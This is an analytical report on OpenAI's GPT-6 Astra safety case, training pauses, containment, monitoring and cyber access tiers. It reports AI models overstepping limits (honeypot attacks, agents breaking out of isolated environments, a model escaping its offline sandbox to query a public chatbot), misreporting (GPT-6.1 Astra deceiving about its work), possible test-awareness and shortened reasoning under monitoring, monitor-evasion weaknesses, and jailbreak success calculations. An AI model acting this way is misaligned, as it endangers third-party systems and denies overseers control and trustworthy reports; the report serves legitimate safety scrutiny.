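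At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in about 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real task in 1.3 percent of runs. When OpenAI repeated the test with a slightly updated version in late September, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 59.6 percent of runs and succeeded in 53 percent, while Astra again made no attempts. Both models ran without production cyber safeguards, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

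The difference between the two models is far too large to be chance, but Astra's zero attempts do not mean that its true rate is zero. OpenAI does not state the number of runs in the text, but it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the real task in 0.3 percent of the repeated runs, which requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had as many, and the runs were independent, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a group of 1,200 agents, the size of July's group, would make about 12 attacks.

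On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to be clearer about such limits. The card now states that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The honeypot test involved only two planted services during unusually hard hacking exercises, so it is limited evidence about other kinds of work.

The revision also says that OpenAI did not build training exercises to imitate the honeypot or the July attack, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The zero is therefore some evidence that Astra applies a broader lesson from its training to an unfamiliar situation. If OpenAI had trained Astra on near copies of the test, the same result would show only that the model had learned to avoid that particular trap.

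That conclusion depends on whether Astra knew it was being tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique of the system card on the forum LessWrong, accepts the Critical rating but treats the zero as a warning. The critic thinks that Astra probably recognised the honeypot, and that a model which misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it would also have avoided it. The critic would have found a fall of half to three quarters in attacks more reassuring than a sudden fall to almost none.

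A well-behaved model and one that recognises traps would both score zero, so the score cannot distinguish between them. That requires other evidence, which is mixed. The critic discusses and rejects the objection that, on this reasoning, no result could count in Astra's favour.

Some of the evidence supports the critic. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate experiment, testers told Astra to attack the honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none, although nobody had asked it to hide anything.

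A change in training across the whole GPT-6 family explains Astra's lack of honeypot attempts at least as plausibly as concealment does. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made no attempts either, and GPT-6 Sol did not become evasive when told about a monitor. When Astra reasoned about the exercise as a test, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built, so awareness of the trap does not by itself keep a model out of it. A critic could reply that a capable model need not write down its thoughts about a trap, and OpenAI stresses in its revised card that it can measure only the awareness that a model puts into words.

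OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, the test can be treated like one whose answers were in the training data. The company found significantly more of this reasoning in the honeypot exercise than in the replayed coding tasks. By that standard, the honeypot result, the most widely quoted finding about Astra's behaviour, is weaker evidence than the 53 percent fall in flags on the replayed tasks.

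### OpenAI as judge of its own model

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the safeguards and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It based that decision on an internal report on the safeguards, and only a summary of the report is public.

OpenAI has answered this concern piecemeal. It withheld parts of the report because they might help attackers. Before release, it had outside organisations test both Astra's cyber capability and its resistance to misuse. In August, it also said it intended to involve external organisations as it extends its framework to cover training. These are good reasons to trust particular measurements, but none of them gives an outsider a say in whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even telling the US government about the delay was optional. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had done so voluntarily.

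The lack of independence is a bigger problem for the decision to release Astra than for its rating. A Critical rating delays a product and restricts what the company can sell, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid one. Having the most dangerous model has some publicity value, but probably not enough to outweigh the delay and restrictions. The judgment that the safeguards were sufficient, by contrast, allowed OpenAI to start selling Astra two days after rating it.

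OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on release would also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company therefore had to decide how much risk to accept and how much defensive work to give up, and its framework does not quantify either.

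## Halting internal work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its research and training at least five times and cancelled one release. The dates in the table come from OpenAI, and some are incomplete.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | Research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Case-by-case review, with changes to some of the work |
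| Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | New safety and security requirements for training |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Moving the work to an environment that met them |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Repairs, after agents had attacked the research environment in tests |
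| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the summer measures as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. After stopping tool use, OpenAI restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then went through the remaining work case by case.

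OpenAI gives no start date for the two-week pause, but it described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began by 4 August. The company did not conclude until 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Axios reports that members of OpenAI's technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference that week that the company had slowed its testing while it upgraded security. The pause therefore looks like a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to the capability threshold, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

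The pause covered only RL on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's description does not mention pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It is unclear how much the hold delayed the largest RL run. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so the run may or may not have begun before the hold. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted the largest one.

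On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still lacked environments that met the new requirements. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first. This order was sensible because pausing safety research would delay the evidence needed to end the halt.

### Containment before a restart

OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for code that a model writes and for any software that a model's output could compromise. The two layers of network control are meant to keep agents off the internet and other internal networks. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, like the one that July's agents had used as a message board. It reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work.

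Two barriers help most when they fail independently. If each failed in one attempt out of 100, both would fail in one out of 10,000, provided that breaking one made the other no easier to break. A model that is good at finding flaws makes independence less likely, because it can use the same skill on both barriers.

The weight encryption OpenAI announced on 7 August guards against theft, since a thief cannot use an encrypted copy without the key. But the weights must be readable while the model runs, so the machines running it still need protection.

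### What monitoring costs and when it stops a run

Monitoring is meant to catch an agent getting past these barriers. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for an alert to go out. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

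Together, the two limits would leave an agent about an hour to act before it was stopped. The agents in July took almost 13 hours to gain control of Hugging Face's clusters, so stopping them within an hour would have prevented most of the intrusion.

The estimated overhead of roughly 20 percent applies only to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, and it varies substantially between workloads. The increase for a whole training run is smaller, because RL also uses compute to update the model. As a hypothetical example, if a run took 100 days on a fixed set of chips without monitoring and used 70 percent of its compute for inference, monitoring would add 14 percent, or 14 days. That delay would be as long as OpenAI's two-week pause, and it would recur on every similar run.

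### The escape on 20 September

By September OpenAI had replaced the live internet in its frontier training with an "offline world" of stored web pages. On 20 September a research model got out of it while trying to identify a person from clues connected with a blog post. When its search tool did not help, the model used a configuration error to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the chatbot could not identify the person and asked for more information.

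The escape did little harm, but the response went badly. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed. *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (Diario TI, 2026) adds that staff eventually cancelled the run by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

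IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the safety-case guidelines OpenAI published eight days later propose pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. By itself, that rule would probably not have helped on 20 September, because someone was already looking at the alert. It would be safer to pause the run as soon as a serious alert arrives and let staff restart it if the alert proves false. This would waste some computing time, but an agent could no longer run for hours while an alert remained unresolved.

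### The evidence for restarting in October

OpenAI paused its frontier RL training and internal inference for 11 days. It resumed them on 1 October and gave its reasons on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Outsiders therefore could not examine the evidence until three weeks after the restart.

The company had added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the chatbot queries, and had decided not to resume training the model responsible. It had also used teams of agents, running on its most cyber-capable models, to attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure. Its researchers gave the agents code, configuration details and hints.

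The agents found vulnerabilities in the outside connections that OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as finding them in "almost every one of these services". Agents also escaped from virtual machines and passed messages between machines that OpenAI had isolated from one another. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers have since released corrected versions.

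OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's main positive evidence, which was that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is much narrower than a claim that agents cannot get out. There could still be a route that takes effort to exploit, which may not be much of an obstacle to a model that can develop zero-day exploits. Agents could also get out in full view of the monitors, as happened on 20 September.

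OpenAI gave its attacking agents details that an agent in training would normally have to discover for itself, which makes the result more convincing. But the test can reveal only the gaps that current models can find. OpenAI accepts that future models may find others, and has reserved computing power to keep testing.

The evidence also depends on the monitors working. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the fixes.

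OpenAI will continue to run its frontier training and most of its evaluations without live internet access until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those improvements.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

While training was paused, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not one of the paused models. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) quotes a Wall Street Journal article based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about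 what it had and had not done, and that it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe.

Neither problem is an increase in cyber capability, so the Critical threshold alone does not explain the cancellation. But OpenAI's argument for releasing the original Astra had relied first on the model's tendency to stay within its instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking, OpenAI could not have made that argument for it as confidently.

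Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. The company kept the underlying base model, which it hoped to use for further RL runs and later GPT-6 models. The cancellation is good evidence that a failed alignment test can stop a release at OpenAI, but it does not show what the company would do if a profitable, well-liked model failed one.

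OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company promoted it for complex professional work and said it had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one benchmark of such work. The launch came under considerable competitive pressure, days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

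OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, presents the safety case for the release. It assesses the model against the Critical cyber threshold and covers its use inside the company and the safeguards around it. It also has a section on "blocker deception", which presumably means dishonesty by a model when something blocks its task. That would be close to one of the faults Jain described in GPT-6.1.

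The next day, OpenAI said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The Safety Advisory Group's role in the company's new stage-by-stage safety reviews sounds optional, since OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by a board committee. OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed and that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed.

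### Anthropic's narrower halts

Anthropic halted less work than OpenAI did. It stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until 31 August. It also reported a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks during training.

The pause in external evaluations protected the public from badly configured tests, but it also kept outsiders from checking the cyber capability of Anthropic's unreleased models. If development continued during the pause, those models could have become more dangerous before outsiders could test them again. A developer that stops outside testing can avoid this by also delaying any release that depends on those tests.

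Both companies eventually restricted internet access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI published its own policy. A lasting restriction may protect outsiders more than a short pause, because the risk returns when a paused run restarts in the same environment.

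Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold before 2026, and in February the company rolled back its general pledge to pause, so its summer halts were probably voluntary. OpenAI's framework did contain a rule about halting, so the company's actions can be compared with what it had promised.

### The promised halt and the actual one

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, after the two-week pause had ended and four days after the largest RL run had resumed. The rating led to no new general halt. Some outlets, including Fortune, reported in August that OpenAI had already determined Astra to be Critical, but in its 18 August post OpenAI said only that Astra might be.

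This sequence is defensible if the safeguards were adequate. The framework also requires stronger safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and the company slowed down before it was certain. If the necessary safeguards were ready by 28 August, a further halt on 1 September would have achieved nothing. But there is reason to doubt that they were adequate, because three weeks after the large run restarted, another model got onto the internet and continued for hours after an alert.

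The restart conditions were also vague. OpenAI said it would keep the largest run on hold until it had tested its safeguards and established "more evidence of alignment". It then announced that new requirements were in place, but did not give a test score or rate of misbehaviour that the run had to meet. Outsiders could not predict when the hold would end, or tell afterwards whether the model had met the conditions or the company had relaxed them.

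OpenAI has been more specific about restarting another model, which its staff had used for very long tasks, including mathematical research. IT Brief New Zealand reports that during a limited internal rollout the model kept probing its surroundings after meeting restrictions, whereas earlier systems had tended to stop. OpenAI withdrew access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also strengthened the model's alignment over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before allowing restricted use again. A test based on the original failure is a clear restart condition if the developer publishes the result and does not train the model on the test.

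OpenAI was changing its safety rules and its team while deciding when to restart work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, while some of its halts were still in force. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several recent departures, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of AI safety teams. These changes make OpenAI's own assurance less reliable as the only check, though they don't show that it restarted too early.

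The September guidelines would make future decisions more demanding. Several senior people, such as the responsible research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. If three reviewers judged independently and each had a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal weakness, at least one would spot it 87.5 percent of the time. But they would read the same documents and work for the same chief executive, so the improvement over a single reviewer would be smaller. Managers would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, giving them a reason to take it seriously.

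The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI has started to apply them. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it announced in October that large-scale attacks by its own agents are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed.

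### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, arguing that a careful developer stopping alone would not stop progress. Rivals would still build equally capable models, those with weaker safeguards might take the lead, and the developer that paused would have less influence over how others build them.

This argument depends on the length of the pause. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, total 25 days. AISI put the cyber performance of leading open-weight models four to seven months behind that of closed ones, so a 25-day delay would leave most of that gap intact. OpenAI still released Astra in early September, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company of its size could evidently withstand short pauses, but this is weak evidence about a six-month pause, which could close the whole gap.

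It also matters who would overtake the developer that stops. If either OpenAI or Anthropic pauses and the other moves ahead, the new leader has broadly similar safeguards. Anthropic's argument is much stronger when a developer with far weaker controls is close behind. It supports checking the competition before a long pause, but it doesn't justify ruling out pauses in general.

The argument is least persuasive when applied to unauthorised action by a developer's own models. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Pausing a badly contained run protects organisations like these from that run, whatever other companies do. A rival's agents might attack them whether or not the developer pauses.

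Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's summer pause as a possible guide for handling safety concerns. She argued that pacing development means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. This avoids the objection that a pause of a few weeks is an empty gesture, but someone still has to judge how much time is enough. Axios noted that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will allow enough time.

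A conditional pause would reduce a company's risk of falling behind. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi proposed that Anthropic hold back new Opus and Mythos models until about the end of the year, because Claude Opus 5.5 already gave it a clear lead. Anthropic could release sooner if OpenAI upgraded Astra or its cheaper Sol model, or if anyone else plausibly caught up. The commitment would therefore have lapsed on 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Anthropic would have lost little, but the pause would have ended just as competition increased. The proposal concerns releases, which rivals can see, whereas a similar deal on training would need a way for each company to check what the other was running.

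OpenAI's leaders also want their rivals to be bound by the same rules. In August, Altman said that the industry had to coordinate on shared safety standards, although OpenAI was acting alone for the moment (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the website ai-today.org, relays the company's later statement that its pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February. In June, it called for a global pause, according to Axios, so the two companies disagree less about whether to stop than about how much each should do before the other agrees.

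## OpenAI's access tiers: Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promised paying ChatGPT customers access within days but reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It could do both because two separate safeguards limit what customers can get from a model. Filters screen requests and answers, and OpenAI can switch them off for individual accounts. The model's refusals come from training and are part of its weights, so removing them usually means training a second version. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary Astra users get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not with creating exploits.

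### From trusted access to Blue and Red

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme in December 2025 and expected its next models to reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first launch it treated as High, followed in February 2026. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refused fewer security requests. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* notes that OpenAI presented this access as broader than Anthropic's, which went to a small group of large companies.

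Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* (2026) lists three levels of access available by May: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with "Trusted Access for Cyber" for verified defensive work, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber with stricter checks on the customer. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a preview until its full release in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

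OpenAI introduced the present tiers on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the filters. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security research, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. To compare the tiers, OpenAI measured how often the models in each would carry out advanced offensive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits.

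| Access in August 2026 | Model | Intended work | Offensive requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without filters | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vulnerability research, proving exploits, testing defences | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses them even without the filters. Blue unlocks the defensive work that the filters block by mistake. OpenAI picked the requests from the offensive end of the range, but TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes them as those that defenders usually make, which makes the general models look less useful than they are. TechRadar could not independently verify the figures.

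GPT-5.6-Cyber refused less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but was not clearly more skilled. It was better at demonstrating how serious an unknown flaw was, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It also scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench under the standard limits. Theft of the Red models would therefore be more dangerous than their scores suggest. A thief who copied the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol would still have to get past its refusals, but OpenAI has already trained most of those out of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

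### Checking the customer

OpenAI accepts individuals and organisations that do authorised security work. Individuals show a government identity document and go through know-your-customer checks run by Persona, an identity-verification company, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Customers make legal attestations and accept restrictions on use. According to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*, that tier requires separate approval.

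These checks are much better at establishing who someone is than at predicting what they will do. A penetration tester with a clean record can still attack a system without its owner's consent, and the model may have no evidence of a contract beyond the tester's claim. For GPT-6 Cyber, the Red model it released in November, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for that model only from approved networks.

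Stolen accounts are a separate danger. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a hardware security key, a physical device that holds the login secret and makes it hard to steal by phishing. Members without one can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. This is a clear rule for losing access, but it covers account security rather than misuse. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not explain what conduct would lead a customer to lose access, who would decide, or whether the customer could appeal.

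The more people OpenAI admits, the more likely it is that someone unauthorized will gain control of an account. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If, hypothetically, 3,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of their account in a year, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would lose control. This is a good reason to keep Red smaller than Blue and to keep monitoring accounts after approval.

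### The layers for everyone else

Ordinary customers are subject first to the model's trained refusals and then to the classifiers. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, summarises how the classifiers worked for GPT-5.6. Some read the model's internal activity as it wrote, and if the pattern looked harmful, the system held back the answer until a second check decided whether to block it. Separately, a fast classifier picked out conversations about hacking, and a slower model then assessed whether the answer broke OpenAI's rules.

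For accounts that it judges risky, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests, and its monitors look across several conversations. This can help catch an attacker who splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI did not explain in its September announcement how it decides that an account is risky. A security researcher who often asks about exploits presumably looks riskier than most customers, so a crude measure would also restrict defenders who have not yet joined Daybreak.

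In the last layer, OpenAI's staff look for abuse that the filters missed and act against the people responsible. These layers can be useful without stopping every harmful answer. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described the aim as making malicious use at scale harder while leaving everyday security work possible.

### Why 91.5 percent is not the odds against an attacker

Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. According to the system card, it used automated attackers to write a fixed set that would defeat its earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not just learned to refuse one attacker's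 prompts.

The refusal rate is an average over prompts, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently, with the same probability as an average prompt in the set, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in *n* attempts would be 1 − *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the refusal rate.

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol (*r* = 0.59) | Astra (*r* = 0.915) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
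| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |

On these assumptions, Astra slows an attacker down considerably but does not stop a patient one. The assumptions treat attempts as independent, but an attacker learns from each refusal, and anyone who finds a prompt that works reliably can reuse or sell it. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the fixed set without its production filters, so the whole system should do better than the model alone.

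Repeated attempts also increase the risk of a ban. Suppose that each attempt gets a harmful answer with probability *s*, gets the account banned with probability *b*, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is *s*/(*s* + *b*). If *s* is 8.5 percent and *b* is 20 percent (an invented figure), the attacker succeeds about 30 percent of the time, however many attempts they are willing to make. With five accounts used one after another, the chance rises to about 83 percent. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new account after a ban, and the identity checks that OpenAI describes are for people who want more access, not for ordinary customers.

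OpenAI ran a second test that more closely simulates a persistent attacker. Automated attackers adapted their approach to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although its training had not included these attackers. The result at a large budget is a better guide to Astra's robustness than the 91.5 percent in OpenAI's announcement.

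### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and planned to offer it to the rest over the following weeks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, counts it as the company's fourth cybersecurity model of the year. The model is a version of Astra with further training in security research. OpenAI rates it Critical, a change from the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber.

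With that rating, a lot depends on the customer checks. OpenAI's first argument for selling Astra was that the model refuses most harmful cyber requests, but OpenAI built the Cyber models partly to refuse less. Preventing their misuse therefore depends on vetting, monitoring and the limits OpenAI keeps on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
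|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, exploiting a given flaw | 48.5% | 42.4% | 32.1% |
| Web penetration testing, share of flaws found | 40.3% | 32% | Not reported |
| RemoteExploitBench | 95% | Refused every task, with Blue access | Not reported |

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent on ExploitGym in June, while its successor scored 32.1 percent, even though OpenAI says the successor is better at the test. OpenAI had probably moved to a new, more secure version of ExploitGym by August, which would mean that earlier scores are not comparable with later ones. Astra's score dates from September, so it can probably be compared fairly with GPT-6 Cyber's, which differs by six points.

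The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the required way. If OpenAI's new version of the benchmark kept those programs, the highest possible score is 60 to 70 percent, and GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5 percent means it solved roughly 70 to 80 percent of the solvable ones.

The RemoteExploitBench results show a difference in what the tiers' models agree to do more clearly than a difference in skill, because Astra's refusals don't show whether it could have completed the tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so its score of 95 percent implies a test of about 20 tasks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra agrees to try them.

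The results on real software are more impressive. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, as saying that several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the browser. In the Linux kernel, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and produced working exploits for 948 of them, including 588 that nobody had known about. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 in July. The exploits would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

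The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. A criminal group could afford that. If the figure is accurate, lack of access to the model is what keeps such a group from doing the same work, and this is the best argument for gating.

Sources disagree on how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the owners had patched all of them, but ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that work on other fixes was continuing. The second account is more plausible, since Help Net Security says Mozilla had fixed "many" of the Firefox flaws, not all.

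### Staying within bounds

In the ExploitGym honeypot test, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a service outside its task in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both models ran without the safety instructions that OpenAI gives them in deployment. When GPT-6 Cyber was tested with those instructions, it made no such attacks.

The improvement is almost 80-fold, but a rate this low rests on very few violations. A rate that rounds to 0.07 percent needs at least 1,334 runs, which would mean a single violation. With one violation in about 1,400 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.4 percent. The result also doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is less obedient than Astra, which made no such attempts in its own honeypot test. If that test had 300 runs, a model with a true rate of 0.07 percent would still make no attempts about four times in five.

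A rate of 0.07 percent matters when a customer runs many agents. With 1,200 independent agents, roughly the number on July's message board, the chance of at least one violation would be about 57 percent. At the predecessor's rate, about 66 of them would break the rules. Agents that can talk to each other are not independent, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so one violation could lead to more.

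The result is also weaker evidence of good behaviour in general than Astra's was. OpenAI had not trained Astra on imitations of the July attack, but GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation modelled on it, according to The Vanguard USA. The score may therefore be less predictive of how the model behaves on a customer's network, where the forbidden shortcuts look different.

Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, tested Red models in a mock power plant. Given very little information, a model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers and found two zero-days in engineering software. OpenAI adjusted its safeguards afterwards. Dragos is a partner of OpenAI, but the result suggests that the separate limits on critical infrastructure address a real risk.

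International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification of these figures is limited, and most of them come from OpenAI's own tests. Disclosure has improved in one respect. When OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6-Cyber, it promised to publish the system card later, whereas its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement included a link to one. However, when it set up the tiers, OpenAI did not publish how many customers Red had, what share of applicants it rejected or how long approval took. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the approval process is careful or whether it favours large customers.

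### What defenders pay

By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra's monitors also interrupted their work. If a monitor pauses work in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops, which is worse for a security team that runs long automated jobs overnight.

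OpenAI did not say in its announcement how often its filter interrupts legitimate work. When attacks are rare, most of the requests flagged by even a good filter can be harmless. For illustration, suppose that 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95 percent of the flagged requests would be harmless. Vetting helps by identifying users who are even less likely to make malicious requests, so that OpenAI can safely remove the filter for them.

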